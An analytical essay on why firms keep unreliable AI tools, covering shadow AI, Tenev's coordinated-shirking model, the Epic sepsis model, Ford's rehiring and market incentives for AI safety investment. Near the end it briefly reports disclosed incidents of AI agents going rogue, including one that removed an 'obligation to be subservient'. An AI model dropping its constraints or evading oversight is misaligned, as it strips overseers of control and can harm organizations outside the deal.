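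The next three reasons in TrustedTech's list are about avoiding attention. Of the decision-makers, 24% worried that their organization would see how often they used AI and that this could affect their careers, 23% thought that using more AI could raise doubts about their abilities, and 23% were concerned about monitoring by their manager. Like participants in the experiments described earlier, these people expected AI use to lower their standing, so status is less likely to be their motive.

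Hiding AI use is also common. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees who used AI said they had hidden it, for instance by presenting AI-written content as their own. That figure covers approved tools as well as shadow AI.

This evidence doesn't rule out status as a motive. Few people would tell a survey company that they use a tool to impress others, and someone who hides the tool can still win admiration for the finished work. But that person has a reason to pick a tool that produces good work, or at least work that looks good to the people judging it. Some employees gain standing from using AI openly. In TrustedTech's survey, 51% of decision-makers said their workplace celebrated and encouraged AI use, compared with 25% of junior employees. Such encouragement could explain why people use AI, but not why they use a tool their employer hasn't approved.

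### Senior staff who break the rules

Shadow AI is especially common among the people who set and enforce the rules. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports Cybernews's figures of 93% for executives and senior managers, 73% for managers and 62% for professionals. The survey of 1,003 people probably included few executives, so the 93% is imprecise. TrustedTech's figure of 65% for senior decision-makers comes from a much larger group.

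TrustedTech says shadow AI use rises almost perfectly with seniority, but it reports 36% for entry-level employees, above the 31% average for everyone below the decision-makers. The security company UpGuard found a different pattern in two surveys of 1,500 people in total. TechCentral.ie's *Shadow AI is widespread and executives use it the most* (2025) reports that executives had the highest rate of regular use, while middle managers and lower-level employees had the highest rates of use overall.

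Some of senior staff's use of unapproved tools may be less of a breach than it appears, because an executive may have the authority to approve a tool but skip the paperwork. Senior staff may also use more AI overall, so they would use more unapproved tools even if they cared about the rules as much as anyone else.

Managers who use unapproved AI tools can weaken the rules for everyone, because they will find it awkward to punish others for doing the same. Suppose an unapproved tool saves an employee $20 worth of time a week, and being punished for using it would cost the employee $500. If the chance of punishment is 10% a week, the expected penalty is $50, which is enough to deter the employee. If managers' reluctance lowers that chance to 2%, the expected penalty is only $10, and the employee is better off ignoring the rule.

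A stricter ban may have little effect on senior staff. In a TrustedTech survey, 37% of decision-makers said they would keep using AI tools if their workplace banned the tools and they faced disciplinary action, compared with 19% of employees below them. Senior staff also tend to handle more sensitive information, so a ban that mainly restrained junior employees would leave much of the risk in place.

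The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey gives another reason to doubt bans. Among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. The comparison exaggerates how badly bans work because only AI users answered these questions. That excludes employees who obeyed a ban and leaves those more willing to break rules.

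None of these surveys followed employees over time, so they can't show that junior staff copy their bosses. Executives who have switched to personal accounts also probably have less reason to get the approved tool fixed or replaced, because they no longer run into its faults. Employees who follow the rules have to keep using it.

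## Why unreliable tools stay in use after their faults are known

Employees who follow the rules may know that their approved AI tool is poor, and so may the managers who could replace it. Ignorance explains keeping a tool less well than it explains buying one, because a firm that has used a tool for a year has seen at least some of its failures. By then the firm also has records, habits and contracts built around the tool, so deciding whether to keep it is different from the original choice.

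Suppose errors from one AI tool cost a firm $60,000 a year, while errors from an equally priced rival would cost $20,000. A firm buying its first tool should pick the rival. A firm that already uses the worse tool would have to spend $100,000 to move its records, retrain staff and rewrite instructions. Switching would save $40,000 a year, so it would take two and a half years to pay off. If the firm expects to need the tool for only two more years, keeping the worse one is cheaper.

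Some firms may keep a faulty tool even when dropping it would be profitable. One possible reason is that so many people use the tool that the firm can't hold any of them responsible for it.

### Tenev's model of coordinated shirking

Coordinated shirking happens when a group skips the vetting of a technology because too many people use it for their employer to punish any of them. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, sets out a mathematical model of it. Nicholas Tenev works at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, but wrote the paper independently. The model has five steps:

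1. A manager commits to a policy on how often she will replace workers whose work fails.
2. A new technology reaches some of the workers. If it is good, it raises a user's output. If it is bad, the user produces nothing.
3. Each worker with access either pays a cost to vet the technology or shirks. Vetting gives a verdict, which is sometimes wrong.
4. Each worker decides whether to use the technology. The manager pays a bonus to those who do, before anyone knows the results.
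5. The manager sees whose work failed, but not who did the vetting. She can punish failure only by replacing people, and each extra replacement costs more than the last because she hires the cheapest candidates first.

Tenev gives no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. A worker produces 1 with the old method and 1.3 with a good new technology. The technology has a 90% chance of being good, and vetting gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Vetting costs a worker 0.02, the bonus is 0.05, and keeping the job is worth 0.4 in future pay. Replacing a share x of the workforce costs 20x² times the workforce's normal output, so replacing 10% of the workers costs a fifth of that output and replacing 40% costs more than three times that output.

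#### When a worker will vet

Vetting costs the worker 0.02 directly. It also gives an unfavorable verdict 18% of the time, and the worker then gives up the 0.05 bonus. Half of these verdicts are false alarms. The average loss from forgone bonuses is 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009, which brings the total cost to 0.029.

Vetting saves the worker from using a bad technology 9% of the time. If the manager replaces a share γ of workers whose work fails, avoiding that risk is worth 0.09 × 0.4 × γ, or 0.036γ. The worker will therefore vet only if γ is at least 0.029 / 0.036, or about 0.81, which means the manager has to replace roughly four in five of them.

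#### When the manager will punish

If everyone with access vets the technology, they use a good one 81% of the time and produce 1.3 each. They stay with the old method 18% of the time and produce 1. The other 1% of the time, the technology is bad and they don't catch it, so they produce nothing. Expected output per user is 0.81 × 1.3 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.233. If nobody vets, it is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so vetting adds 0.063 per user.

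Workers vet a technology because the manager threatens to replace those who fail, but carrying out that threat is expensive. In the model, vetting errors are shared, so when vetting misses a bad technology, every user fails at once and the manager has to replace 81% of them. If a share h of the workforce has access, replacing them costs 20 × (0.81h)², or about 13h². Such a failure happens 1% of the time, so the average cost is 0.13h², while the benefit of vetting is 0.063h. The cost exceeds the benefit once h passes about 49%, and beyond that point the manager won't commit to punishing anyone.

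| | Up to 49% of workers have access | More than 49% have access |
|---|---|---|
| Do workers vet? | Yes | No |
| Expected output per user | 1.233 | 1.17 |
| Chance that every user's work fails | 1% | 10% |

Even an unvetted technology is worth using on average, because its average of 1.17 is above the old method's 1. But in rare cases the technology turns out to be bad, and if 90% of the workforce is using it, total output drops to a tenth of normal.

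The model also explains why people might keep using a tool they know is faulty. When few workers have access to it, using it brings a bonus of 0.05 but an 81% chance of losing a job worth 0.4, an average loss of 0.32. When most workers have access, users get the same bonus with no risk of losing the job.

In Tenev's model of adoption, each worker chooses between the new technology and the old method. It is a theory about incentives and doesn't measure how often people behave this way.

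### The parallel with mortgage pricing

Tenev's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. In the early 2000s, banks commonly used a formula called a Gaussian copula to price securities made from bundles of risky mortgages. The formula estimated how likely many borrowers were to default at the same time. When more borrowers defaulted together than it predicted, the securities lost much of their value.

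Tenev cites interviews in which the researchers MacKenzie and Spears had already found "pervasive dissatisfaction" with these formulas in the industry as early as 2006. But the formulas let traders claim a deal's full expected profit at once, which raised their bonuses before anyone knew how the mortgages would perform. Traders who wanted to use an alternative also had trouble convincing their firms' risk controllers that their positions were properly hedged. Abandoning the standard tool was therefore harder than the model assumes.

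Many people in finance lost their jobs in the crisis, although the model predicts that large groups escape punishment. Tenev replies that no single worker could have prevented the crash by avoiding the formula, so the threat of layoffs gave nobody a reason to vet it. He also accepts that the simple model leaves out many other causes of the crisis.

### Remedies and objections

The most direct remedy is to pay workers for what they produce. Tenev argues that capping bankers' bonuses, as the European Union did in 2013, may worsen shirking by moving pay from bonuses to fixed salaries. If results take years to appear, a firm can pay in stock or reserve the right to take bonuses back.

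In the numerical example, a small reward for good results would not be enough to make vetting worthwhile for the worker. Vetting adds 0.063 to the worker's output and costs the worker 0.02, so the worker would need to receive about 32% of the output to break even. Rewarding results also depends on the manager eventually seeing which work failed. Where errors stay hidden, paying for output could lead to less checking, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem.

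Another remedy is for the firm to commit in advance to replacing the most senior person in any group whose work fails. That person then has a reason to vet the technology. Once they do, the next most senior person who is still shirking has the same reason, and so on down the list. Tenev compares this to a traffic officer who can stop only one car but always stops the first in a group of speeders.

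According to Tenev, having one person test the technology and tell everyone else would solve the problem in the model if it happened before workers made their choices. Once a tool is in general use, the manager would also have to act on the test result, because workers who know about a flaw can still gain by ignoring it.

Firms can also punish managers. In Tenev's model, the manager answers to nobody and can't forbid the technology. A real board can replace the one executive who approved a tool, at the same cost whether ten people used it or ten thousand. That would work much like the seniority rule, provided the board knows who approved the tool.

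Applying the model to AI is speculative, as Tenev acknowledges. He wrote in June 2025 that generative AI had not yet caused a failure on the scale of 2008. AI tools also tend to fail on some tasks and not others, so different workers would make mistakes at different times, and a manager could realistically punish those failures one by one. The model fits better if a single fault affects everyone at once, for example after a seller updates an AI system that a whole industry uses.

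### Escalation of commitment

A manager may also keep a poor tool to avoid admitting that choosing it was a mistake. In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action, especially one they were responsible for starting. Suppose the firm with the $60,000 error bill paid $200,000 to install its tool. That money is gone whether or not the firm switches, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But the manager who approved the spending may count it anyway, because switching would make the $200,000 look wasted.

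The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated escalation of commitment in 1976 in an experiment where business students divided a company's research money. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists another attempt, from 2022, as mixed.

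The evidence on past spending is stronger. In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found that people who had already put more money and time into a project were more likely to escalate their commitment to it. Much of the research uses students and imaginary projects, but Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested two proposed remedies in a working organization (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). They found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one. Reducing the risk that a project would fail did not have the expected effect.

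None of these studies is about AI. If the effect applies to AI tools, firms would probably be more likely to drop a failing tool after the manager who bought it leaves. A company's purchasing and personnel records could show whether that happens.

### Blame and famous suppliers

The career fears behind reputational herding can also lead managers to keep a famous supplier's tool, because a manager who replaces it takes the blame for any disruption the change causes.

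This explanation is plausible but has the least evidence. The closest example is the mortgage traders, who had to justify leaving the standard formula but not using it. Tenev suggests that an analyst who used the industry's usual pricing formulas could reasonably expect no damage to his career even if the formulas proved unsound. That is an inference about incentives, and it concerns a standard method rather than a famous company. Researchers could test the idea by describing the same AI failure to groups of employers, changing only the supplier's name, and asking how much they blame the manager.

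### Switching costs and bundling

A seller can make switching less attractive by bundling, or including a tool in a larger product that the customer already pays for. Suppose the firm's current tool comes free with software it needs anyway, while the more dependable rival costs $30,000 a year. The rival would still reduce the cost of errors by $40,000 a year, but the firm would save only $10,000 a year by switching. The $100,000 cost of switching would then take ten years to recover, instead of two and a half if the tools were priced the same.

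Hospital software is a good place to look for this effect because hospitals can't easily replace the systems that hold their patients' records. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of these systems, also offers a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and early treatment improves the chances of survival.

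#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a statistical formula rather than a language model. Every 15 minutes it calculated a risk score from a patient's records, and a high score triggered an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom flagged sepsis that doctors had not already acted on.

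The model's discrimination score, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Guessing scores 0.5. Tech Brew (2021) misreported the score as meaning that the model was correct 63% of the time. When the model raised an alert, the patient had sepsis only 12% of the time, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff therefore had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

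Epic's higher figures came from defining sepsis differently. Its developers identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition of little use to hospitals.

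Before this study appeared, hospitals may have used the model because they didn't know how well it worked, since many relied on the seller's figures and didn't run their own tests. That explanation is weaker after the study, but one hospital's result didn't establish how well the model worked at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital where the model scored 0.83 had much less reason to drop it than one where it scored 0.47.

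#### What changed afterward

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals could adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

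| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination across the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better on every measure at all four health systems. It still gave many false alarms, flagging roughly four to eight patients for each real case. The study measured predictions and didn't test whether the alerts saved lives. It also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count result by then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

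Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second. That was four years after the Michigan study and three years after the second version's release. Michigan Medicine appears to have used the first version for its alerts until about November 2024, although its own researchers had shown how poorly it performed there.

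These hospitals' choice is close to a true case of keeping less reliable AI when a dependable alternative exists. Their existing supplier offered the second version, and they could have compared the two on their own patients, although the independent results didn't appear until February 2026. The case is also direct evidence about how organizations select AI, because the hospitals were choosing between two versions of an AI tool.

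The cost of changing suppliers can't explain the delay, since both versions came from Epic. Upgrading still takes work, though. All four health systems in the study first adjusted the new version with their own historical data, which requires skilled staff. Some of the 100 organizations may have found in testing that the first version worked well enough for them, or may have stopped paying attention to it. Epic's count doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

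Bundling better explains why hospitals first chose Epic's model over other companies' models. In 2021 Epic supplied 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and its model already had access to their records. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* describes startups that now offer competing models, but its headline suggests that accuracy alone won't win customers. This fits the bundling explanation but doesn't prove it, because hospitals may have had other reasons to prefer Epic.

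The Michigan study also qualifies the argument that one tester could share results with everyone. A capable team tested the model and published its findings, yet many hospitals were slow to act. Because results vary so much from place to place, each hospital has a reason to run its own test, but also an excuse to ignore tests done elsewhere.

#### Federal disclosure rules

From January 2025, the US government required sellers of certified health record software to give hospitals and other users 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, including the tool's known risks and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). On October 26, 2026, the federal health technology office issued a final rule ending this requirement. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) puts the savings from the whole rule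 at $1.55 billion, but the rule also removes many requirements unrelated to AI.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter rules will leave developers more time for hospitals' particular needs and give hospitals more products to choose from. More competition could make switching easier, but hospitals will find it harder to compare products if sellers no longer have to disclose how the products perform. The old requirement had limits too. Epic had already published performance figures for its first sepsis model, but only an independent test showed that they didn't apply to the decisions doctors had to make.

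### Companies that changed course

Some organizations drop or restrict AI that disappoints them. STAT reports that the first Epic model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. A hospital that turns off the alerts has stopped using the tool, but one whose doctors ignore them still officially uses it and gets little benefit.

In a well-documented case outside medicine, the carmaker Ford "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product, as its head of vehicle hardware engineering, Charles Poon, admitted, according to Motor1. Over about three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers to train younger staff, reprogram ineffective AI tools and look for faults in designs before production. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes them as a mix of former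 Ford employees and people from its suppliers.

Ford came to rely less on AI alone and changed how it supervised AI, but it did not abandon the technology. Some accounts make this sound like a simple return from machines to people. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford let its veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality in June. According to Rogelberg, the hiring took place over three years, and Ford still relies heavily on AI. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alert a worker when something looks wrong.

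Ford's quality appears to have improved, as it rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new-car quality. The company credits the engineers, AI and a change of culture, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Ford still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, though its executives say these costs come from older problems and should fall.

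Ford's failures were hard to overlook because recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. These accounts don't show that AI caused the recalls, but the expense gave senior executives a reason to examine the whole process. Experienced engineers were also available and could work alongside the existing systems. Ford could fix the problem without writing off its AI or punishing the staff who had relied on it, so neither escalation nor the cost of mass replacement kept it from acting.

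The four health systems that moved to Epic's second version could measure the model's mistakes by comparing its scores with patients' later diagnoses, and the replacement worked inside the software they already had. Amazon, too, could allow Claude Code without giving up Kiro. A firm can probably change course more easily by adding a check or an alternative than by declaring the original purchase a failure.

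It is unclear how common such reversals are. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) reports that companies are rehiring people after AI failed to deliver the expected savings, but a company can rehire staff and still keep the tool. *AI Rollback* (2026) reports a survey by CambrianEdge.ai, an AI vendor, in which 18% of organizations had abandoned or scaled back AI projects after problems with quality or adoption. The vendor blames poor collaboration between employees and AI. In the same survey, 62% of organizations had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work, so they would struggle to collect the kind of evidence that persuaded Ford and the hospitals to change.

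## What buyers' choices do to developers' incentives for safety

When customers drop an unreliable AI tool, its developer loses revenue and has a reason to improve it. The developer has less reason to improve the tool if customers keep using it or never notice its errors.

If buyers reward capability they can see, such as a high benchmark score, more than they reward reliability, and developers invest in whatever brings in revenue, then developers across the industry will invest too little in making AI reliable and safe.

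### Harm to buyers and harm to others

Reliability and safety need separate treatment because their failures harm different people. If a tool misreads invoices, the firm that bought it bears most of the cost, so a well-informed firm will pay for a tool that makes fewer mistakes. But an AI agent can also damage the systems of a company unconnected to the buyer or the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and a buyer who thinks only of profit will pay little to prevent it.

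Suppose a developer can make either of two improvements, each costing $30 per customer per year. The numbers are invented.

| Per customer per year | Fewer invoice errors | Fewer intrusions into other firms' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | $30 | $30 |
| Harm to the buyer prevented | $50 | $10 |
| Harm to others prevented | $5 | $60 |
| Most that an informed, self-interested buyer would pay | $50 | $10 |

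The developer can sell the first improvement at a profit but would lose money on the second, even though the second prevents more harm in total. Better information can fix underinvestment in reliability but not in safety for third parties, because the buyer in the last column is already fully informed and still won't pay for it.

AI may already be harming organizations that didn't buy it. By September 26, 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Any of them that weren't OpenAI customers could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

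Developers spend money on safety that few customers ask for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The plans show that revenue isn't developers' only motive. But a company can weaken a voluntary plan when a competitor gets ahead, and outsiders who would be harmed have no contract to enforce.

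### What buyers say they want

The most quoted figures on the first premise come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes its 2024 survey, in which organizations moving to a new language model most often cited security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that in mid-2025, 61% cited performance as a reason for switching provider, 36% price, and only 22% security and compliance.

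The two surveys differ too much for their results to form a trend, so they don't show that buyers stopped caring about safety within a year. The categories changed, and a firm worried about harmful answers would fit under "security and safety" but perhaps not under "security and compliance". The 2024 list also had separate entries for performance and expanded capabilities, which a respondent in 2025 might have combined. The 2024 question was about moving to a new model, which a firm can do without leaving its supplier, while the 2025 question was about changing supplier. The 2025 survey also included AI start-ups, whose own products depend on how well the model performs.

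In the mid-2025 survey, only 11% of firms had changed supplier in the previous year, while about two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had kept the same model. The 61% figure is based either on the small group that had changed supplier or on all the firms surveyed, most of which would have been describing a switch they hadn't made.

It is also hard to tell whether the answers support the premise, because "performance" can include reliability, and "security" often means protecting the firm's own data, which does not protect outsiders.

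The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 heads of technology and interviewed more than two dozen buyers about their buying criteria. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability since the previous year. One executive said that "all the models perform well enough now" for most tasks, so price mattered more.

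This supports the premise, but it suggests that buyers give reliability less weight because they think they already have enough of it. They may be wrong, since people are poor at judging a tool from its answers. For highly visible or demanding uses, companies in the survey still preferred the most advanced models from well-known brands, a preference that again could reflect a mix of capability, reliability and reputation.

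In a16z's next survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when those offered a suitable product. Their reasons included trust, easier integration and easier purchasing. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) questioned 100 senior executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, and acknowledge that the sample was not random. Trust in a supplier is also not evidence that its product makes fewer mistakes.

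The two investors disagree about who leads the market, and each puts a company it has invested in at the top. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo's year-end report, estimates that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. In a16z's 2026 survey, OpenAI received about 56%. The samples explain at least part of the gap, since Menlo included start-ups and a16z studied only large companies. The results on buyers' motives probably depend just as much on which companies the investors surveyed.

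### What buyers pay for

Spending is better evidence of what buyers value than survey answers are. The nearest thing to a measure of what they will pay for quality comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzes 100 trillion tokens of use on the service, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Some expensive Anthropic models were among the most used, which the study interprets as a preference for quality and reliability.

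The figure compares different models, so it doesn't show how buyers would respond if one model changed its price. If every model cost what it was worth, cheap and expensive models might get equal use, even though customers would leave any developer that raised its price. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reliability from the effects of capability, speed or fame.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as software developers who want the option to switch, and therefore as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

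Tully and colleagues report that start-ups took 91% of AI application revenue in finance and operations. They argue that established accounting software sellers such as Intuit QuickBooks were slower to release AI products because their customers demand high accuracy. If this is right, a seller can lose business by being careful. But the market was still small, Menlo has invested in one of the start-ups it names, and the start-ups' products may have been accurate enough. In IT and data science, where reliability and close integration matter more, established companies held their position.

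None of this shows how much buyers would pay for reliability itself. Researchers could measure that by asking purchasing managers to choose between pairs of tools that differ in price, average success rate and number of unflagged errors. In the invoice example at the start, tool B's errors cost $19,550 less than tool A's, so a manager who understood the figures should be willing to pay up to that much extra for B. If managers would pay much more for a higher success rate than for an equally valuable reduction in unflagged errors, that would directly support the first premise.

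### The case that dependable products win

Many investors and sellers don't think business customers keep using less reliable AI when dependable alternatives exist. a16z argues that a product that works in a demonstration can fail in use because real users are unpredictable and company data is messy. It cites Air Canada's chatbot as a warning. On this view, AI companies compete by constraining their models until they are reliable enough for business. In an earlier a16z survey, reported in 2024, an executive said that "getting an accurate answer is worth the money".

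The argument is strongest where customers find errors quickly. Wang, Kahl and Xu report that when software developers tried Cursor, a newer AI coding tool, their willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot dropped by 48 points on a standard scale from −100 to 100. The drop may have come from differences in features rather than reliability, but it shows that experience can change buyers' minds when they can compare results directly.

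Buyers who care only about capability also pay for some reliability without meaning to, because more capable models were mostly more reliable in the Princeton tests. But discrimination, the quality that made tool B cheaper than tool A, did not noticeably improve with capability on one set of tasks.

Customers' reluctance to switch models weakens competition on reliability. Companies told a16z in 2025 that they had written pages of instructions for one model and would need a lot of engineering time to make another work as dependably. As a result, developers keep customers for longer whether their products stay reliable or become less so.

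### Where the revenue comes from

There is reasonable evidence that business customers could influence developers. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, OpenAI has said that these customers provide more than half its revenue. Wang, Kahl and Xu attribute Anthropic's growth to its most advanced models, which three quarters of its customers in the survey were using. A developer would conclude from those results that improving capability brings in customers.

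Most of the money comes from a small group of businesses, however. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

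An AI developer that follows revenue will give most attention to programmers, who need reliability least because they can test AI-written code. This could change as more spending goes to customer service and support, where a chatbot's mistakes reach customers directly. That category rose from 0.8% of assigned spending in June to 13.3% in October.

The second premise is also incomplete, because AI developers depend on investors as well as revenue. OpenAI, for example, spends far more than it earns, and its investors may care more about future capability than about current customers' complaints. That would strengthen the argument's conclusion, though a major accident could frighten investors too.

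### A model of safety investment

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, sets out mathematically how much safety a market would produce if everyone sought only profit. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents through lost reputation or fines, while the developer bears none directly. Events happen in this order:

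1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data used. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/N^β, where N is the total safety work in its chatbot. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b sets the extra cost of accidents from imperfect training and β sets how quickly more training reduces it. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the agency's own data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data helps less with travel bookings than the agency's own data does.

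An agency keeps adding data until additional data would cost more than it saves. If its profit falls by A when its unit cost rises by one, and the price of data is λ, its target for N is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Suppose β is 1, bA is 400 and λ is 1, which makes the target 20. If the developer contributes 5, the agency adds 15. If the developer raises its contribution to 12, the agency adds only 8, and the total is still 20. The extra work saves the agency money but doesn't make the chatbot safer. Safety improves only once the developer contributes more than 20 by itself.

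#### Competition and bargaining

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, who then do the same. With β at 1, five agencies, and services halfway between unrelated and identical, their target under Tsoy's formulas is 53% above the level that is best for industry profit and about 3% below the level that is best once consumers' gains from the market count too. But adding rivals also reduces each agency's profit, and with it the return on safety.

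The developer, by contrast, may invest too little. Suppose that spending $60,000 on safety would save ten agencies $10,000 each. The developer has half the bargaining power, so it would recover half of the $100,000 in savings through higher fees. It would lose $10,000 by investing, so it doesn't. The agencies could pay the full $60,000 together and still be $40,000 better off, but each one bargains alone, after the developer has decided.

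In the model, the developer invests at least as much in safety when firms pay a subscription as when they pay per token. Per-token pricing adds to a firm's cost for each sale, so the firm sells less and the developer captures a smaller share of the value of safety.

#### Rules that work and rules that backfire

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never makes the AI less safe. If the law required the agencies' chatbots to reach 15, nothing would change, because they already reach 20 without it. A minimum of 30 would make them safer. Regulators could also audit the developer's model, raise fines for accidents or subsidize safety work. But strict rules and fines reduce profits, which could lead agencies to stop using the AI or the developer to leave the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but require public money.

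Tsoy contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one developer and one firm and in which weak safety rules can lower total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of investment costs and its omission of competition among firms and the details of bargaining. A rule could plausibly backfire if it made one company responsible for safety and the other then cut its own effort by more than the first increased its effort. Both results are theoretical, so regulators would need evidence on how developers and their customers divide safety work before relying on either.

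Tsoy's model partly supports the argument about underinvestment, since a developer may spend too little even when all its customers are informed and careful. But several of its assumptions favor safety. The agencies know how safe the developer's AI is when they bargain over the fee. If they didn't, as in a market for lemons, the developer couldn't charge more for safety. The main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic accidents, so it is of little use for studying the externalities that matter most. It also has only one developer, whereas real firms can threaten to buy from another.

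### Whether disclosed incidents cost developers customers

In September 2026, OpenAI published its first reports under a new framework for disclosing its agents' misbehavior. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the reports include a case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". If buyers punish unsafe behavior, OpenAI should have lost business afterward.

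Ramp's data show no obvious loss. In August, before these reports, the data pointed to OpenAI regaining ground on Anthropic among American companies (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). In October, the first full month after the reports, 40.6% of businesses paid OpenAI, the same share as in September. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points to 44.8%. Spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

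The share of paying businesses is a poor way to detect dissatisfaction. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts any payment during the month, so a business that cut its use of OpenAI by 90% would still count as a customer. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) also finds that companies usually add a second AI developer and rarely replace the first. Ramp's figures support this. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about 70% of OpenAI's customers, and any of them could have moved sensitive work to Anthropic without closing their OpenAI account.

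If customers were moving away from OpenAI, their spending would show it. Their spending on OpenAI grew, though it might have grown faster without the incidents. Customers may also need months to change suppliers, and they have little reason to leave if they expect every developer's agents to misbehave. Some may even have thought better of OpenAI for publishing the reports. A weak reaction from customers has one benefit for safety, because a company that loses customers by being open will disclose less next time.

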